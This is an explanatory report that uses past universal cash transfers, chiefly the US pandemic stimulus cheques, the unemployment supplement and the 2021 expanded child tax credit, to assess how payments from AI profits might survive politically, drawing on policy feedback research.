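# Emergency cash transfers as evidence on distributing gains from advanced AI

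## What the comparison asks and how durability is measured

Governments have several times paid cash to whole populations, sometimes during emergencies such as the Covid-19 pandemic and sometimes out of revenue from oil and minerals. These payments offer evidence on how to distribute gains from artificial intelligence (AI). If AI firms come to earn very large profits, a government could collect part of them and pay the money out to every resident. Several 2026 proposals for public funds that would hold shares in AI firms have a similar aim. If a government started paying each person $200 a month, what would keep the payments going through a change of government, a recession or ten years of rising prices?

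No country has a long record of paying its people out of AI profits, so earlier transfers are the best evidence available. Governments had to fund those transfers, decide who would get them, and defend or abandon them when circumstances changed. Payments from AI profits would go through the same budgets and elections. But the evidence is indirect. Oil lies within one state's territory, and governments mostly borrowed to pay for emergency aid, whereas AI profits arise in private firms, often in a different country from the people who hope for a share. There are also few cases, and they differ in too many ways to isolate any single cause with statistical confidence.

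### Terms

A cash transfer is money that a government or fund pays to people without requiring goods or work in return, such as a monthly child benefit. A universal transfer goes to everyone in a population, or nearly everyone, regardless of need. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person, such as $500 a month whether or not the recipient has a job. A single relief cheque to every household is a universal transfer but not a basic income, because it does not recur.

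Other terms describe where the money comes from. A windfall is income far above what was needed to prompt the investment or work that produced it. For example, a farmer plants wheat expecting a profit of $50,000, which is enough to make planting worthwhile for her. Harvests then fail elsewhere, the price jumps, and she makes $150,000. The extra $100,000 is a windfall, and it appeals to people who want to share it out because she would have planted without it. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often built from natural resource revenue. A household does something similar when it sells a field, buys shares with the money and lives on part of the returns.

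A citizen dividend is an equal payment to each resident or citizen, presented as a share of common wealth. For example, a village that owns a wood might sell timber each winter and divide the takings equally. The cash may be no different from a welfare payment, but the villagers receive it as owners rather than as people in need. Universal basic capital means giving each person assets, such as shares, instead of a stream of payments. A grandparent might put $5,000 of shares into an account in a newborn's name; a state would do the same for every child. A dividend depends on the legislature each year, whereas an account holder already owns the asset, though its price may fall or she may sell it too early.

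### Three measures of durability

A transfer can last in one respect and fail in another, so durability needs more than one measure. The first is legal survival, which means that the statute behind the payment remains in force and money still goes out under it. Two common legal devices, sunsets and appropriations, put this at risk. A sunset is a date written into a law on which a benefit ends unless legislators renew it. An appropriation is a legislature's decision, usually yearly, to release public money for a purpose. A benefit that depends on appropriations can remain in law while the legislature cuts or stops its funding.

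The second measure is real value, meaning what the payment buys after inflation. It equals the payment divided by one plus the inflation rate, once for each year that has passed. If prices rise 20% a year, a fixed payment of $100 a month is worth about $83 in starting prices after one year, $58 after three years and $40 after five (100 ÷ 1.2⁵ = 40.2). This happens even if the law stays the same and every payment arrives on time. Even at 3% inflation, the same $100 is worth about $55 after twenty years. The standard protection is indexation, the automatic adjustment of a payment for inflation.

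Coverage, the third measure, is the share of the population that receives the payment. It can fall by decision, as when a government adds an income test, or by neglect, as when registration closes and nobody enrols children born afterwards. Losses on different measures multiply. If coverage drops from 95% to 60% during the five years of 20% inflation, the average real payment per head of population falls from $95 to about $24, even though the law is still in force.

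The measures can also conflict. A finance minister short of money may drop the richer half of recipients to keep the full value for the poorer half. Someone concerned with poverty may call that a success, but someone who regards the payment as an owner's share will not. Payments from funds are also harder to judge, because the payout rule, the formula that sets how much a fund releases each year, may follow investment returns and make the payment swing from year to year. Averages over several years test such a payment more fairly than comparing one good year with one bad one.

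### How a benefit can create its own defenders

Political scientists use the theory of policy feedback to explain why many benefits outlast the governments that introduced them. Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics, for example by creating beneficiaries who defend it. The idea goes back at least to the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted the later research into two kinds of effect: policies give people resources and incentives, and they influence how people understand the political world. Benefits work as "spoils", which give recipients a motive to organise. One of his examples, from Theda Skocpol's work, is the pension for American Civil War veterans, who organised to demand better terms after legislators had already made the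 pensions more generous.

The fullest account of the steps concerns Social Security, the US public pension. Older Americans went from the least politically active age group to the most active, and Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, traced part of the change to the pension. It gave older people money and, by making retirement possible, free time. They also took more interest in politics because their living standard now visibly depended on a government programme. The pension gave them a common identity too, which interest groups could use to recruit them. As Pierson noted, the largest such group, the AARP, attracted members partly by selling them health insurance, which gave people a private reason to join an organisation that also lobbied. By the late 1980s it had 28 million members. When politicians proposed cuts, older voters had the capacity to resist, and the AARP was ready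 to mobilise them.

Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, tested whether dependence on Social Security drives political activity. Political participation normally rises with income, but dependence on Social Security falls. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older Americans drew over 80% of their income from the programme, while the richest fifth drew 18%. If self-interest matters, poorer pensioners should be more active on this issue than richer ones. In survey data from 1990, the likelihood of contacting an official to complain about Social Security payments did fall as income rose. Voting or donating with the programme in mind rose with income at first and then fell. These results are suggestive rather than firm, because only 235 older respondents answered the questions, few of them had contacted anyone, and a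 complaint about payments could concern a late cheque as easily as a proposed cut.

The last part of the mechanism is politicians' incentives. Pierson (1996), in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, argued that cutting a benefit differs from creating one because a cut imposes a definite loss on an identifiable group in return for a small, uncertain gain to everyone else. Suppose a government takes $100 a month from one million pensioners and passes the saving to 20 million taxpayers. Each taxpayer gains $5 a month. The pensioners will notice their loss, but hardly any taxpayer will change a vote over $5. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, makes the two groups' reactions differ even more. Pierson cited experiments in which people accepted greater risks to avoid becoming worse off, and US electoral research in which dislike of a candidate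 influenced voters more than approval did.

He checked the argument against Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden, where governments had strong reasons to cut, and found that they trimmed programmes a good deal but dismantled little. Sweden was the hardest test. Its public deficit passed 14% of national output in 1993 under a right-of-centre coalition, which lowered unemployment benefit from 90% to 80% of previous pay but left the structure of the welfare state alone. The coalition also froze adjustments to child allowances, which survived in law but lost real value. A theory about whether programmes survive can easily miss that kind of loss.

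Some benefits are also protected by what Pierson called lock-in, where people make commitments around a policy that are hard to undo. Social Security pays today's pensioners out of today's contributions, so a switch to private saving would force one generation of workers to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. A monthly dividend creates no commitment that binding unless people start to rely on it when they borrow or retire.

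### The conditions attached to the theory

Popularity alone does not make a benefit safe. In her review, Campbell listed the programme features on which feedback seems to depend. The first is the size of the benefit. The Model Cities programme, part of the US War on Poverty in the 1960s, spread its money so thinly that no constituency formed to protect it. Recipients must also see the benefit and trace it to government. Many Americans who receive help through tax breaks do not recognise it as a government benefit, and they do not defend it as one. Duration matters because a pensioner will benefit from a successful campaign for life, whereas a student or an unemployed worker will probably have left the programme before the campaign succeeds. It also helps if beneficiaries can find one another and if other voters can imagine becoming beneficiaries.

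The way a benefit is administered can reverse this effect. Recipients of US cash assistance for poor families deal with caseworkers whose decisions can seem arbitrary, and they participate in politics even less than their low incomes would suggest. Social Security recipients have the opposite experience. They paid contributions while they worked and regard the pension as theirs by right. Recipients of a payment from AI profits would not have paid contributions for it. Advocates of a citizen dividend try to establish an equivalent right by claiming common ownership, and whether voters accept that claim is an empirical question.

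Pierson hypothesized, in a list he said needed further testing, that cuts become easier when a government is secure enough to absorb the anger, when a budget crisis lets it present them as a rescue, when it can hide the cuts or its responsibility for them, and when it can change the rules under which legislators decide on taxes and spending. Poor indexation makes cuts especially easy to hide, because inflation reduces the real value of benefits without anyone having to vote for it.

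Researchers disagree about whether universal payments are safer. Campbell reported that universal programmes tend to send recipients a more respectful message, but warned that the label "universal" covers several separate features. In the four countries Pierson studied, universal programmes did not clearly fare better than programmes for the poor. Cuts to programmes for the poor save little money, and conservative reformers object most to universal programmes, which require high taxes.

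Pierson's own argument also gives reason to doubt that a universal dividend would last. Pensioners are a distinct group with a great deal to lose. A small universal payment goes to the entire public, taxpayers included, and a cut that costs each person a little may not anger any group enough to organise. A sunset clause weakens the protection his theory predicts still further, because he counted political inertia among the welfare state's main defences, and inertia works against a benefit that expires unless legislators act.

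Proponents of policy feedback concede that the evidence for it has gaps. Pierson wrote in 1993 that "we do not know" how common these effects are or when they occur. He added that a new policy can also mobilise its opponents, as environmental and safety regulation mobilised American business in the early 1970s. Two decades later, Campbell still found causal effects difficult to establish. Governments rarely assign programmes at random, so a difference in behaviour between two sets of recipients may have existed before either received anything. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, held that feedback does not always occur and that other forces may offset it. Michener (2023), in *Policy Feedback in the Pandemic*, wrote that feedback loops "are not automatic". By then the expanded US child tax credit of 2021 had lapsed, although supporters had expected its popularity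 to make it permanent.

### The cases

The cases are the US pandemic stimulus payments, the 2021 child tax credit, Brazil's emergency aid and some other countries' pandemic programmes, Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend, Iran's monthly cash payments, and Mongolia's and Alberta's payouts from boom revenue. Norway is included as a contrast because it saved its oil money and pays citizens no dividend. OpenAI's abandoned profit cap is included because it was a promise about AI profits themselves. Each transfer was chosen because it had broad reach, arose from an emergency or a resource boom, and turned out differently from the others. Because the cases were picked for variety, they can show how payments last, shrink or stop, but not how likely each outcome is.

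## The US pandemic stimulus payments

The US government sent cash to most of its population three times in just under a year, starting in April 2020. These Economic Impact Payments, usually called stimulus cheques, went to about 165 million Americans and cost $837.5 billion, according to *Stimulus Checks*, a June 2022 summary by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. *Three rounds of stimulus checks* (2022), a federal oversight page that uses tax data to the end of 2021, gives a total of $814 billion.

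### Amounts, delivery and the people missed

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law signed | 27 March 2020 | 27 December 2020 | 11 March 2021 |
| Per adult | $1,200 | $600 | $1,400 |
| Per child | $500 | $600 | $1,400, and the same for adult dependants |
| Income limit for the full amount | $75,000 single, $150,000 couple | Same | Same |
| Income at which a single person without children got nothing | $99,000 | $87,000 | $80,000 |
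| Payments | 168.2 million | 152.4 million | 175.8 million |
| Cost | $280 billion | $147.9 billion | $409.6 billion |

In the first two rounds, the payment shrank by $50 for every $1,000 of income above the limit. A single worker earning $90,000 got $450 in the first round and nothing in the second or third. Gelman and Stephens (2022) calculated in *Lessons Learned from Economic Impact Payments during COVID-19* that a couple with two children and an income under $150,000 received $11,400 in all, compared with $1,800 from the 2008 stimulus payments.

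Congress made the payments refundable tax credits, so people who owed no tax could still get the full amount. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already had income, family and bank account details for most households, so it could calculate and send their payments without an application. It also automatically paid people who received Social Security or certain other federal benefits. In the first round, deposits began two weeks after the law was signed. In the third, the IRS began processing payments within a day of the signing, and the IRS (2021) reported sending about 90 million payments, worth $242 billion, within a week. The 2001 tax rebates, mailed as paper cheques, had taken weeks to arrive.

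This method missed people the IRS did not know about. Marr and colleagues, whose work Gelman and Stephens reviewed, estimated that 12 million people would not get the first payment automatically because they neither filed a tax return nor received one of those federal benefits. Three-quarters of them were enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, or in food assistance, so state agencies already had their details. In mid-September 2020, about nine million eligible people still had not been paid. A Treasury inspector identified potentially ten million eligible people in May 2021, and GAO noted that a year later the IRS had no plans to contact them. The first law also excluded citizens who filed taxes jointly with a spouse who had no Social Security number. Congress later relaxed this rule in part.

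Coverage was nevertheless high. In a Census Bureau survey from the summer of 2020, 93% of respondents whose incomes entitled them to the full first payment had received it or expected to. The figure was 89% among married couples with incomes below $25,000 and 95% among those with incomes of $35,000 to $100,000. Only about 3% of the people approached answered the survey, so true coverage among the poorest may have been lower.

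### The unemployment supplement

Congress also raised unemployment benefits. The first relief law added $600 a week to state payments, and a companion programme covered the self-employed, whom state systems normally exclude. The $600 supplement lapsed at the end of July 2020. Congress restored it at $300 that December and later extended it to September 2021.

The $600 weekly supplement to ordinary unemployment benefits was equivalent to $15 an hour for a 40-hour week, about twice the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Many low-paid workers therefore received more while unemployed than they would have earned by working. A small business owner complained to a Senate committee in mid-2020 that the supplement alone exceeded the pay of the firm's lowest-paid employee.

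### What the money did

The cheques and unemployment benefits together replaced a good deal of lost income. Using tax records, Larrimore, Mortenson and Splinter found that a third of tax filers had earnings that fell by at least 10% between 2019 and 2020. Counting unemployment benefits as earnings reduced that share to 24%, and adding the cheques reduced it to 19%. Among the poorest fifth of earners, the share fell from 51% to 37% and then to 25%, while among the richest fifth it hardly changed. On the Census Bureau's Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts tax credits and benefits as income, the first two rounds of cheques lifted 11.7 million people out of poverty in 2020, including 3.2 million children.

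It is harder to establish how much of the money people spent. Estimates for the first round range from about 10 to 66 cents per dollar, partly because researchers studied different people over different periods. The higher figures come from bank and card records. Baker and colleagues followed users of a savings app whose median balance was $98 and found that they spent 37 cents of each dollar within two weeks. Adjusting the sample to resemble the whole population lowered the estimate to 27 cents. Cooper and Olivei tracked prepaid card holders, most of them young and poor, for sixteen weeks and found that they spent 66 cents of each dollar.

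The lowest estimate comes from a national survey of household spending. In *Household Spending Responses to the Economic Impact Payments of 2020*, Parker, Schild and colleagues compared broadly similar households and found that people spent about 10% of the payment on non-durable goods and services in the three months in which it arrived, with little sign of further spending afterwards. Households with few liquid savings spent about 22%. The survey sample represents the country better than the app data do, but the method depends on comparing households that were paid at different times or not at all, and in 2020 nearly everyone was paid at once. Shops and restaurants were also closed in many places, so people may spend more of a payment in normal times.

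Asking people directly gives an estimate in between. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020), in *How Did U.S. Consumers Use Their Stimulus Payments?*, surveyed a large panel of households, who reported spending about 40% of the money on average, saving about 30% and using about 30% to pay down debt. Only 15% said they had mostly spent it, according to the same economists' VoxEU article, *How US consumers use their stimulus payments*. In the Census Bureau survey, about 75% said they had used it mostly for expenses. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, since someone who pays the April rent with a stimulus cheque has used it for expenses without spending more than usual.

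Later rounds seem to have prompted less spending. Karger and Rajan found in prepaid-card data that cardholders spent 46 cents per dollar of the first payment within two weeks and 39 cents per dollar of the second. According to a Peterson Foundation report cited in The National Interest's *Americans Loved the Stimulus Payments, But How Did They Spend It?*, 49% of recipients used the third payment mainly for debt, 32% mainly saved it and 19% mainly spent it. The savings gave families a cushion, as relief payments are meant to do. But opponents of further cheques could easily use the savings to argue against them, because bank balances in every income group were still above their 2019 level months after each round.

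### Why there was no fourth round

Some members of Congress asked for a fourth round of payments, and some wanted a law that would send them routinely in future downturns. Neither proposal came close to passing. Commentators have offered several explanations, some of which fit the evidence better than others.

One explanation is that politicians had presented the money as one-off relief. Each law authorised a single payment, and when Congress passed the third, lawmakers generally understood that it would be the last. US history supports this account. Congress also sent out rebates in 1975, 2001 and 2008, and none of them became a regular payment. But the first pandemic payment was a one-off too, and two more followed it. By late 2021 the emergency had eased, with unemployment down from nearly 15% in April 2020 to below 4%. The one-off design mattered because it left no continuing benefit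 to defend. A household that had already received its $1,400 could not lose it in a vote, and the payments did not meet Campbell's condition that a benefit must last long enough for people to organise around it.

Cost plausibly explains why there was no permanent payment, but it is a weaker explanation for why there was no fourth cheque. The third round cost around $400 billion. Four such rounds a year would have cost about $1.6 trillion, or roughly 40% of federal revenue in 2021, and no government can borrow that much every year without raising taxes or cutting other spending. Congress could have borrowed for a single extra round, as it had for the third with little difficulty. But the Senate was split 50–50, so Democrats needed every one of their own senators, and by then some had a new reason to hesitate.

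US consumer prices were rising at under 2% a year when Congress was drafting the third round of stimulus cheques. Inflation reached 5% in May 2021, 7% in December and a peak of 9.1% in June 2022. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with other rich countries, most of which had spent less. They estimated in 2022 that US pandemic support may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021, but thought the economy might have slid into deflation without it. Their estimate covers all the support, and the third round of cheques made up only about a fifth of the $1.9 trillion relief package of March 2021.

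Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard put more weight on supply. Their 2023 study attributed most of the early surge in prices to energy, food and shortages of particular goods, rather than to an overheated labour market, where firms bid up wages and pass on the cost. Blanchard had no obvious motive to reach this result, since he had warned in early 2021 that the relief package was too large. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because households with extra cash bought more goods than usual, which contributed to the shortages. Saved cheques may have added to demand later. Parker, Schild and colleagues suggested in *Economic impact payments and household spending during the pandemic* that strong household finances may have been supporting demand and prices in 2022.

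Congress probably cared less about how much the payments had raised inflation than about voters' anger over prices, which made it hard for a senator to vote for more cheques. But inflation can explain only why nobody revived the payments, not why they ended, because lawmakers had settled on a final round before prices took off.

### Employers and the end of the supplement

As businesses reopened in the spring of 2021, many owners said they could not find staff because unemployment pay was too generous. From June, about half the states, nearly all with Republican governors, ended the $300 supplement early, and many of them also dropped the programme for the self-employed. The other states kept paying until September, so economists could compare the two groups.

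Kyle Coombs and colleagues compared states that withdrew pandemic unemployment benefits with states that kept them, using bank records for more than 18,000 people who had been on benefits in late April. By early August, the share still receiving benefits had fallen by 35 percentage points more in the states that withdrew, but employment had risen by only 4.4 points more, so about one in eight of those who lost benefits because of the withdrawal had found a job. Average weekly benefits fell by $278, earnings rose by $14, and spending fell by $145. Harry Holzer, Glenn Hubbard and Michael Strain found a larger effect using the government's monthly employment survey, with unemployed people aged 25 to 54 moving into work at a clearly higher rate after the benefits stopped. Both teams' results imply that the supplement kept some people from taking jobs, but they differ on how many. In a wider review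 published with The Hamilton Project, Peter Ganong and colleagues concluded that the effect on work was small during the pandemic, especially by historical standards.

In 2026 Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor who had been general counsel of the White House budget office and then of the health department under President Biden, built a broader theory around employers' opposition. Pierson's theory treats the cost of a benefit as spread thinly over all taxpayers. Bagenstos argues that the pandemic benefits, taken together, also hurt a specific group, employers of low-paid workers. A worker with another source of income can turn down a bad job or hold out for better pay, so each of these employers loses bargaining power. Employers were organised, knew what they were losing, and had reason to act before the benefits became established.

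Bagenstos also argues that supporters of the benefits saw them as a new baseline that recipients would defend, while business groups and their political allies described them to the public as help for deserving people in a rare emergency. That description made any extension look like an abuse. He cites Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's finding that news articles on unemployment insurance in mid-2021 featured interviews with business owners nearly twice as often as interviews with workers. According to Bagenstos, Democrats assumed that the benefits would win support without promotion and did little to offer a rival description. He thinks the same picture of aid as temporary and reserved for the deserving later helped Republicans justify cuts to Medicaid.

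As evidence on bargaining power, he notes that workers quit low-paid service and retail jobs in large numbers in 2021, that employers in those industries raised pay, and that a study of farm labour linked workers' stronger position partly to unemployment benefits. He concedes that none of this is firm proof. He also does not explain why the national quit rate stayed near its record for months after the supplement ended in September 2021. If the benefits had been the main reason workers could leave, quitting should have dropped soon afterwards, unless workers relied on savings instead. A shortage of workers in a fast recovery explains the pattern at least as well.

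The theory also fits some benefits much better than others. It works well for the unemployment supplement, which workers lost when they took a job. The stimulus cheques went to employed and unemployed people alike, so they gave people much less reason to stay at home. Coibion and colleagues found that the cheques had no meaningful effect on how much people worked, except that a fifth of the unemployed said the payment made them search harder for a job. Bagenstos himself attributes the lack of a fourth round mainly to worry about inflation. Health insurance is harder for his theory to explain. Subsidies for people who buy their own cover make it easier to leave an employer who provides it, yet Congress extended the enlarged subsidies in 2022, and they lasted until the end of 2025.

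His account of framing holds up better than his account of power. The cheques and the supplement were designed to be temporary, and most voters had heard both supporters and opponents describe them as emergency aid from the first day. Employers therefore only had to hold Congress to what the public already thought the payments were for. A monthly dividend from AI profits might meet the same resistance if it grew large enough for people to refuse work, but a small one probably would not.

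### Cheques promised since

Politicians have continued to promise cheques. In 2025 President Trump floated a $5,000 "DOGE dividend" funded by savings from federal government cuts, but it was never paid. On 9 November 2025 he promised to use revenue from his new tariffs to pay at least $2,000 a person, excluding people on high incomes. ABC News reported in *Trump promised $2,000 tariff 'dividends,' but they still haven't materialized* (2026) that the White House said its economic advisers were looking into how to do it, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the dividend could be tax cuts already on the president's agenda. Congress had approved no plan, and budget experts told Gore (2025), in *Experts Raise Doubts About Trump's Dividend Payment Proposal*, that the tariffs would not raise enough money.

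The government then lost part of the revenue. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers (Kaufman, *Supreme Court Strikes Down President Trump's Tariffs*, Tax Foundation, 2026). By August, $166 billion was being refunded to businesses (Scripps News, *Retailers are getting billions in tariff refunds*, 2026). Households had no legal claim to any of it, even if they had paid higher prices because of the tariffs.

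In September 2026 Trump raised the offer to $5,000 for every adult citizen if Republicans kept both houses of Congress in the November elections. He compared it to a company's distribution to its shareholders. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress* that the payments would cost about $1.22 trillion, which implies some 244 million recipients. Shared among the same people, the $166 billion in tariff refunds would have come to about $680 each. In one poll 57% of registered voters doubted that he would pay even if his party won. Democrats won both chambers, so the condition was not met, and Congress had not authorised the payments in any case. The pandemic cheques went out within days or weeks because Congress had approved the money and the IRS knew where to send it. The IRS can still send out payments, but nobody has a claim to a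 payment, even one called a dividend, until a legislature authorises it.

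## The 2021 expansion of the US child tax credit

The law that authorised the third stimulus cheque in March 2021 also turned an existing tax break, the child tax credit, into a monthly payment for most American families with children. Congress enacted the change for one year only. Supporters predicted that parents would force Congress to extend it, and the outcome was known by the end of the year. The episode is therefore an unusually direct test of policy feedback.

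### From a tax break to a monthly payment

Before 2021 the credit cut a family's federal income tax by up to $2,000 a year for each child under 17. A credit is fully refundable if the government pays the family in cash any part of the credit left over after its tax bill reaches zero. The child tax credit was only partly refundable, because the law limited the cash payment to 15% of the family's earnings above $2,500, and to $1,400 per child.

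Under the old rules, a single mother who earned $12,500 a year, owed no income tax and had children aged four and eight received a total credit of $1,500, which was 15% of her earnings above $2,500. If she had earned nothing, she would have received nothing. A couple with two children and a $6,000 tax bill received the full $4,000. About 27 million children, including roughly half of Black children, lived in families whose incomes were too low for the full credit, according to figures cited by Michener.

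The 2021 law raised the credit to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child, and extended it to 17-year-olds. It also made the credit fully refundable, so the mother in the example was entitled to $6,600 whether or not she worked. The Treasury paid half of the credit in advance, in six monthly instalments from 15 July to 15 December 2021. The mother received $550 a month and claimed the remaining $3,300 on her tax return in spring 2022. Couples with incomes up to $150,000 got the whole increase. The increase shrank above that level, but couples kept the old $2,000 per child up to an income of $400,000.

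*Child Tax Credit Research Roundup* (Curran, 2022) reports that the monthly payments reached over 61 million children in more than 36 million households. Most parents did not need to apply, because the IRS used past tax returns. As with the stimulus cheques, this method missed some of the poorest families. Estimates cited by Michener suggest that the families of up to 4 million eligible children did not get the advance payments.

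### The prediction and the Senate vote

Supporters intended the one-year credit as a first step and hoped it would prove so popular that Congress would feel compelled to extend it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *You're not getting child tax credit checks anymore. Here's why*. The Economic Security Project's *Child Tax Credit Report* describes the same hope. The group, which advocates cash payments, campaigned for the credit and helped lead a coalition of more than 150 organisations. Rosa DeLauro, a Democratic congresswoman who had worked for a larger credit for two decades, had always worried about the time limit. "You need permanence at the outset," she told the newspaper.

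In the autumn of 2021, nearly all House Democrats voted for the Build Back Better bill, President Biden's main package of social and climate spending. It would have continued the larger credit for one more year and made full refundability permanent. In the Senate, Democrats planned to pass it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. The Senate was still split 50–50, with the vice president to break a tie, and every Republican opposed the bill, so a single Democratic defection would defeat it. The filibuster, which Michener blames for giving one senator so much power, contributed indirectly by ruling out an ordinary bill, which would have needed 60 votes.

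Joe Manchin of West Virginia defected, arguing that more federal spending would worsen inflation. He wanted to restrict the credit to working parents with family incomes below $60,000. He also reportedly told colleagues in private that parents might spend the money on drugs. In December he announced he would not vote for the bill, and the expanded credit lapsed at the end of the month.

His objection about work is harder to dismiss than his objections about inflation and spending. More than 200 economists later signed a letter stating that the credit, at under 0.4% of national output, was too small to affect inflation much. A survey cited by the Economic Security Project found that 91% of recipient families with incomes under $35,000 had used the money for basics such as food, rent and clothing. Researchers also found no drop in employment among recipients in 2021, but parents who expect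 only six monthly payments have little reason to leave a job, so this finding is weak evidence of how parents would respond to a permanent credit.

Manchin had voted for the same credit in March, as part of an emergency package. In December, he did not have to vote to take money away from anyone, because the expansion was already set to expire. That spared him most of the blame that, according to Pierson's theory, deters politicians from making cuts.

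### How much child poverty rose because of the lapse

Child poverty under the Supplemental Poverty Measure rose from a record low of 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, the largest percentage-point increase in estimates going back to 1967. The Census Bureau's *Poverty Measure That Includes Government Assistance Increased to 12.4% in 2022* (2023) attributed most of the rise in overall poverty to the end of stimulus payments and temporary tax credits. The official poverty rate, which excludes both, hardly changed, so a fall in wages is an unlikely explanation. These child poverty rates are as first published, before the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected errors in the underlying poverty thresholds in July 2026. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) reports that the corrections changed the overall rates for 2019 to 2023 by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points,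 with no meaningful change in the trend.

Two studies estimated what the child poverty rate would have been in 2022 if Congress had renewed the credit but let the stimulus payments end. *Record Rise in Poverty Highlights Importance of Child Tax Credit* (Parrott, 2023) put it at about 8.4%, and *What would 2022 child poverty rates have looked like* (Koutavas, Yera and colleagues, 2023) put it at 8.1%. On these estimates, losing the credit accounts for 4.0 to 4.3 points of the 7.2-point rise, or 56% to 60%. Most of the rest probably reflects the end of the stimulus payments, which, according to Parrott, had kept a similar number of children out of poverty in 2021.

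A calculation for 2021 suggests a smaller role for the credit. Without the expansion but with the stimulus payments, child poverty that year would have been 8.1% instead of 5.2%, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Policymakers Should Expand Child Tax Credit in Year-End Legislation*. The 2.9-point difference equals about 40% of the later rise in child poverty.

The estimates differ because the two kinds of aid overlapped. Suppose that wages and other help left the mother in the example $4,000 below the poverty line. In 2021 she gained $4,200 from the third stimulus payment and $5,100 from the expansion of the credit. Either sum would have lifted her over the line, so removing only the expansion would not have made her poor that year. In 2022 there was no stimulus payment, so she would have been poor without the expansion. The 2022 estimates are therefore a better guide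 to the effect of the Senate's decision, although they assume that the expansion would not have changed how much parents worked.

### What recipients told pollsters

The largest set of polls came from Fighting Chance for Families, a project of two progressive organisations. It ran 32 surveys between 23 July 2021 and 14 February 2022, with 42,862 interviews of likely voters and over 7,000 recipients of the credit. Dandekar's *Expanded Child Tax Credit Research Summary* reports that recipients strongly supported the policy and were more likely than others to approve of President Biden. They also rated the economy more highly than other voters did while the payments lasted, but the two groups' ratings converged after the payments ended. Voters trusted Democrats over Republicans by 9 points on supporting parents, but the lead disappeared among those who learned that Democrats had let the credit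 expire.

Voting intentions changed in the same direction. Morning Consult and Politico asked recipients which party's candidate they would choose for Congress, and Quay, in *Voters who benefitted from Biden's expanded child tax credit now lean Republican*, reported the results:

| Survey dates | Democrat | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20 December 2021 | 49% | 37% |
| 5–6 February 2022 | 44% | 43% |
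| 1–4 April 2022 | 43% | 46% |

In less than four months, a 12-point Democratic lead became a 3-point Republican lead. Each survey had about 2,000 respondents and a stated margin of error of 2.5 points, so the shift is too large to be sampling noise. The lapse may not explain all of it, because inflation was rising throughout the period and may have turned other voters against the Democrats too. By April the parties were tied at 43% among all voters. Still, the polls show no sign of lasting gratitude. Recipients seem to have rewarded Democrats for current payments, and their support faded after the payments stopped.

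Support among the wider public was moderate. In an August 2021 survey cited by Michener, 57% of respondents favoured the child tax credit, compared with 66% for food assistance. Programmes to help families with children had 63% support, and those for older people had 81%. Later polls cited by campaigners gave mixed results. In June 2022, recipients favoured the expanded credit by 61% to 21%, but its net favourability among all registered voters was only 10 points. Another poll that autumn found 75% of voters in favour, including 64% of Republicans. Question wording may explain part of the difference, and by then the expanded credit had been gone for most of a year.

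### The effect of the loss on economic sentiment

Recipients noticed the loss, and some apparently felt it for years. Bastian and Harvey (2026), in *When Policy Shapes Perception*, used monthly responses to the University of Michigan's survey of consumer sentiment, which asks people about their own finances and the wider economy. They compared households by how much each stood to lose when the credit shrank. The poorest families lost $3,000 or $3,600 per child, while many richer families lost little or nothing, and childless households lost nothing. If the credit mattered, sentiment should have fallen most in the families that lost most.

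The data fit that pattern. Each $1,000 of lost benefit lowered sentiment by about 1.7 points, or 2.4%. At that rate, the sentiment of the mother in the example, who lost $5,100, would have fallen by almost 9 points, on top of any general decline. Brookings' August 2026 summary of the research, *The loss of the 2021 expanded Child Tax Credit deepened economic pessimism*, reported that sentiment fell by about 9 points among childless households and by almost 20 among families with three or more children. Among higher-income families with children, who lost little, it fell by about as much as among childless households. The effect lasted through 2024 and extended to people's views of the government's economic policy.

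This is stronger evidence than the opinion polls because it compares households that lost different amounts, and because the results held after the economists allowed inflation and interest rates to affect larger families differently. But poor families with several children differ from other households in many ways. They also lost other help, such as universal free school meals in mid-2022, which could explain part of the later gap. The economists also found an improvement in mood when the monthly payments began, but it was smaller and much less precisely estimated. A larger effect from the loss than from the gain would fit the loss aversion in Pierson's theory, although the stimulus cheques of March 2021 make the effect of the gain difficult to measure.

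Interviews with 20 mothers in Boston, Minneapolis and Little Rock suggest why recipients' unhappiness did not become pressure on Congress. According to Children's HealthWatch's *Parent Perspectives on the Child Tax Credit*, many felt angry and cheated when the expanded credit ended, but they were not surprised because they already believed that government programmes often fail to deliver what they promise. The sample is too small to represent all recipients, but such resignation would help explain how losing the credit could make people unhappy for two years without prompting them to organise.

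### Why the prediction failed

Campaigners most often blame the lack of time. When the Senate was deciding, parents had received at most half of the year's money, and surveys suggested that the average recipient took two or three months to understand what the payments were. Michener, drawing on existing feedback research rather than a new survey, thought it unrealistic to expect a constituency to form in under a year. She contrasted the credit with Social Security, which 68% of Americans supported in 1936 and 96% in 1944.

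The comparison supports her argument less than it seems to. Social Security paid no monthly pensions until 1940, so recipients' gratitude cannot explain the 68%. The programme started out popular and, with no expiry date, had time to become more popular. Extra time also does not guarantee survival. The enlarged health insurance subsidies, which also dated from March 2021, had almost five years to gain support and still lapsed at the end of 2025. More time would probably have helped the child credit, but this case does not show how much it needed.

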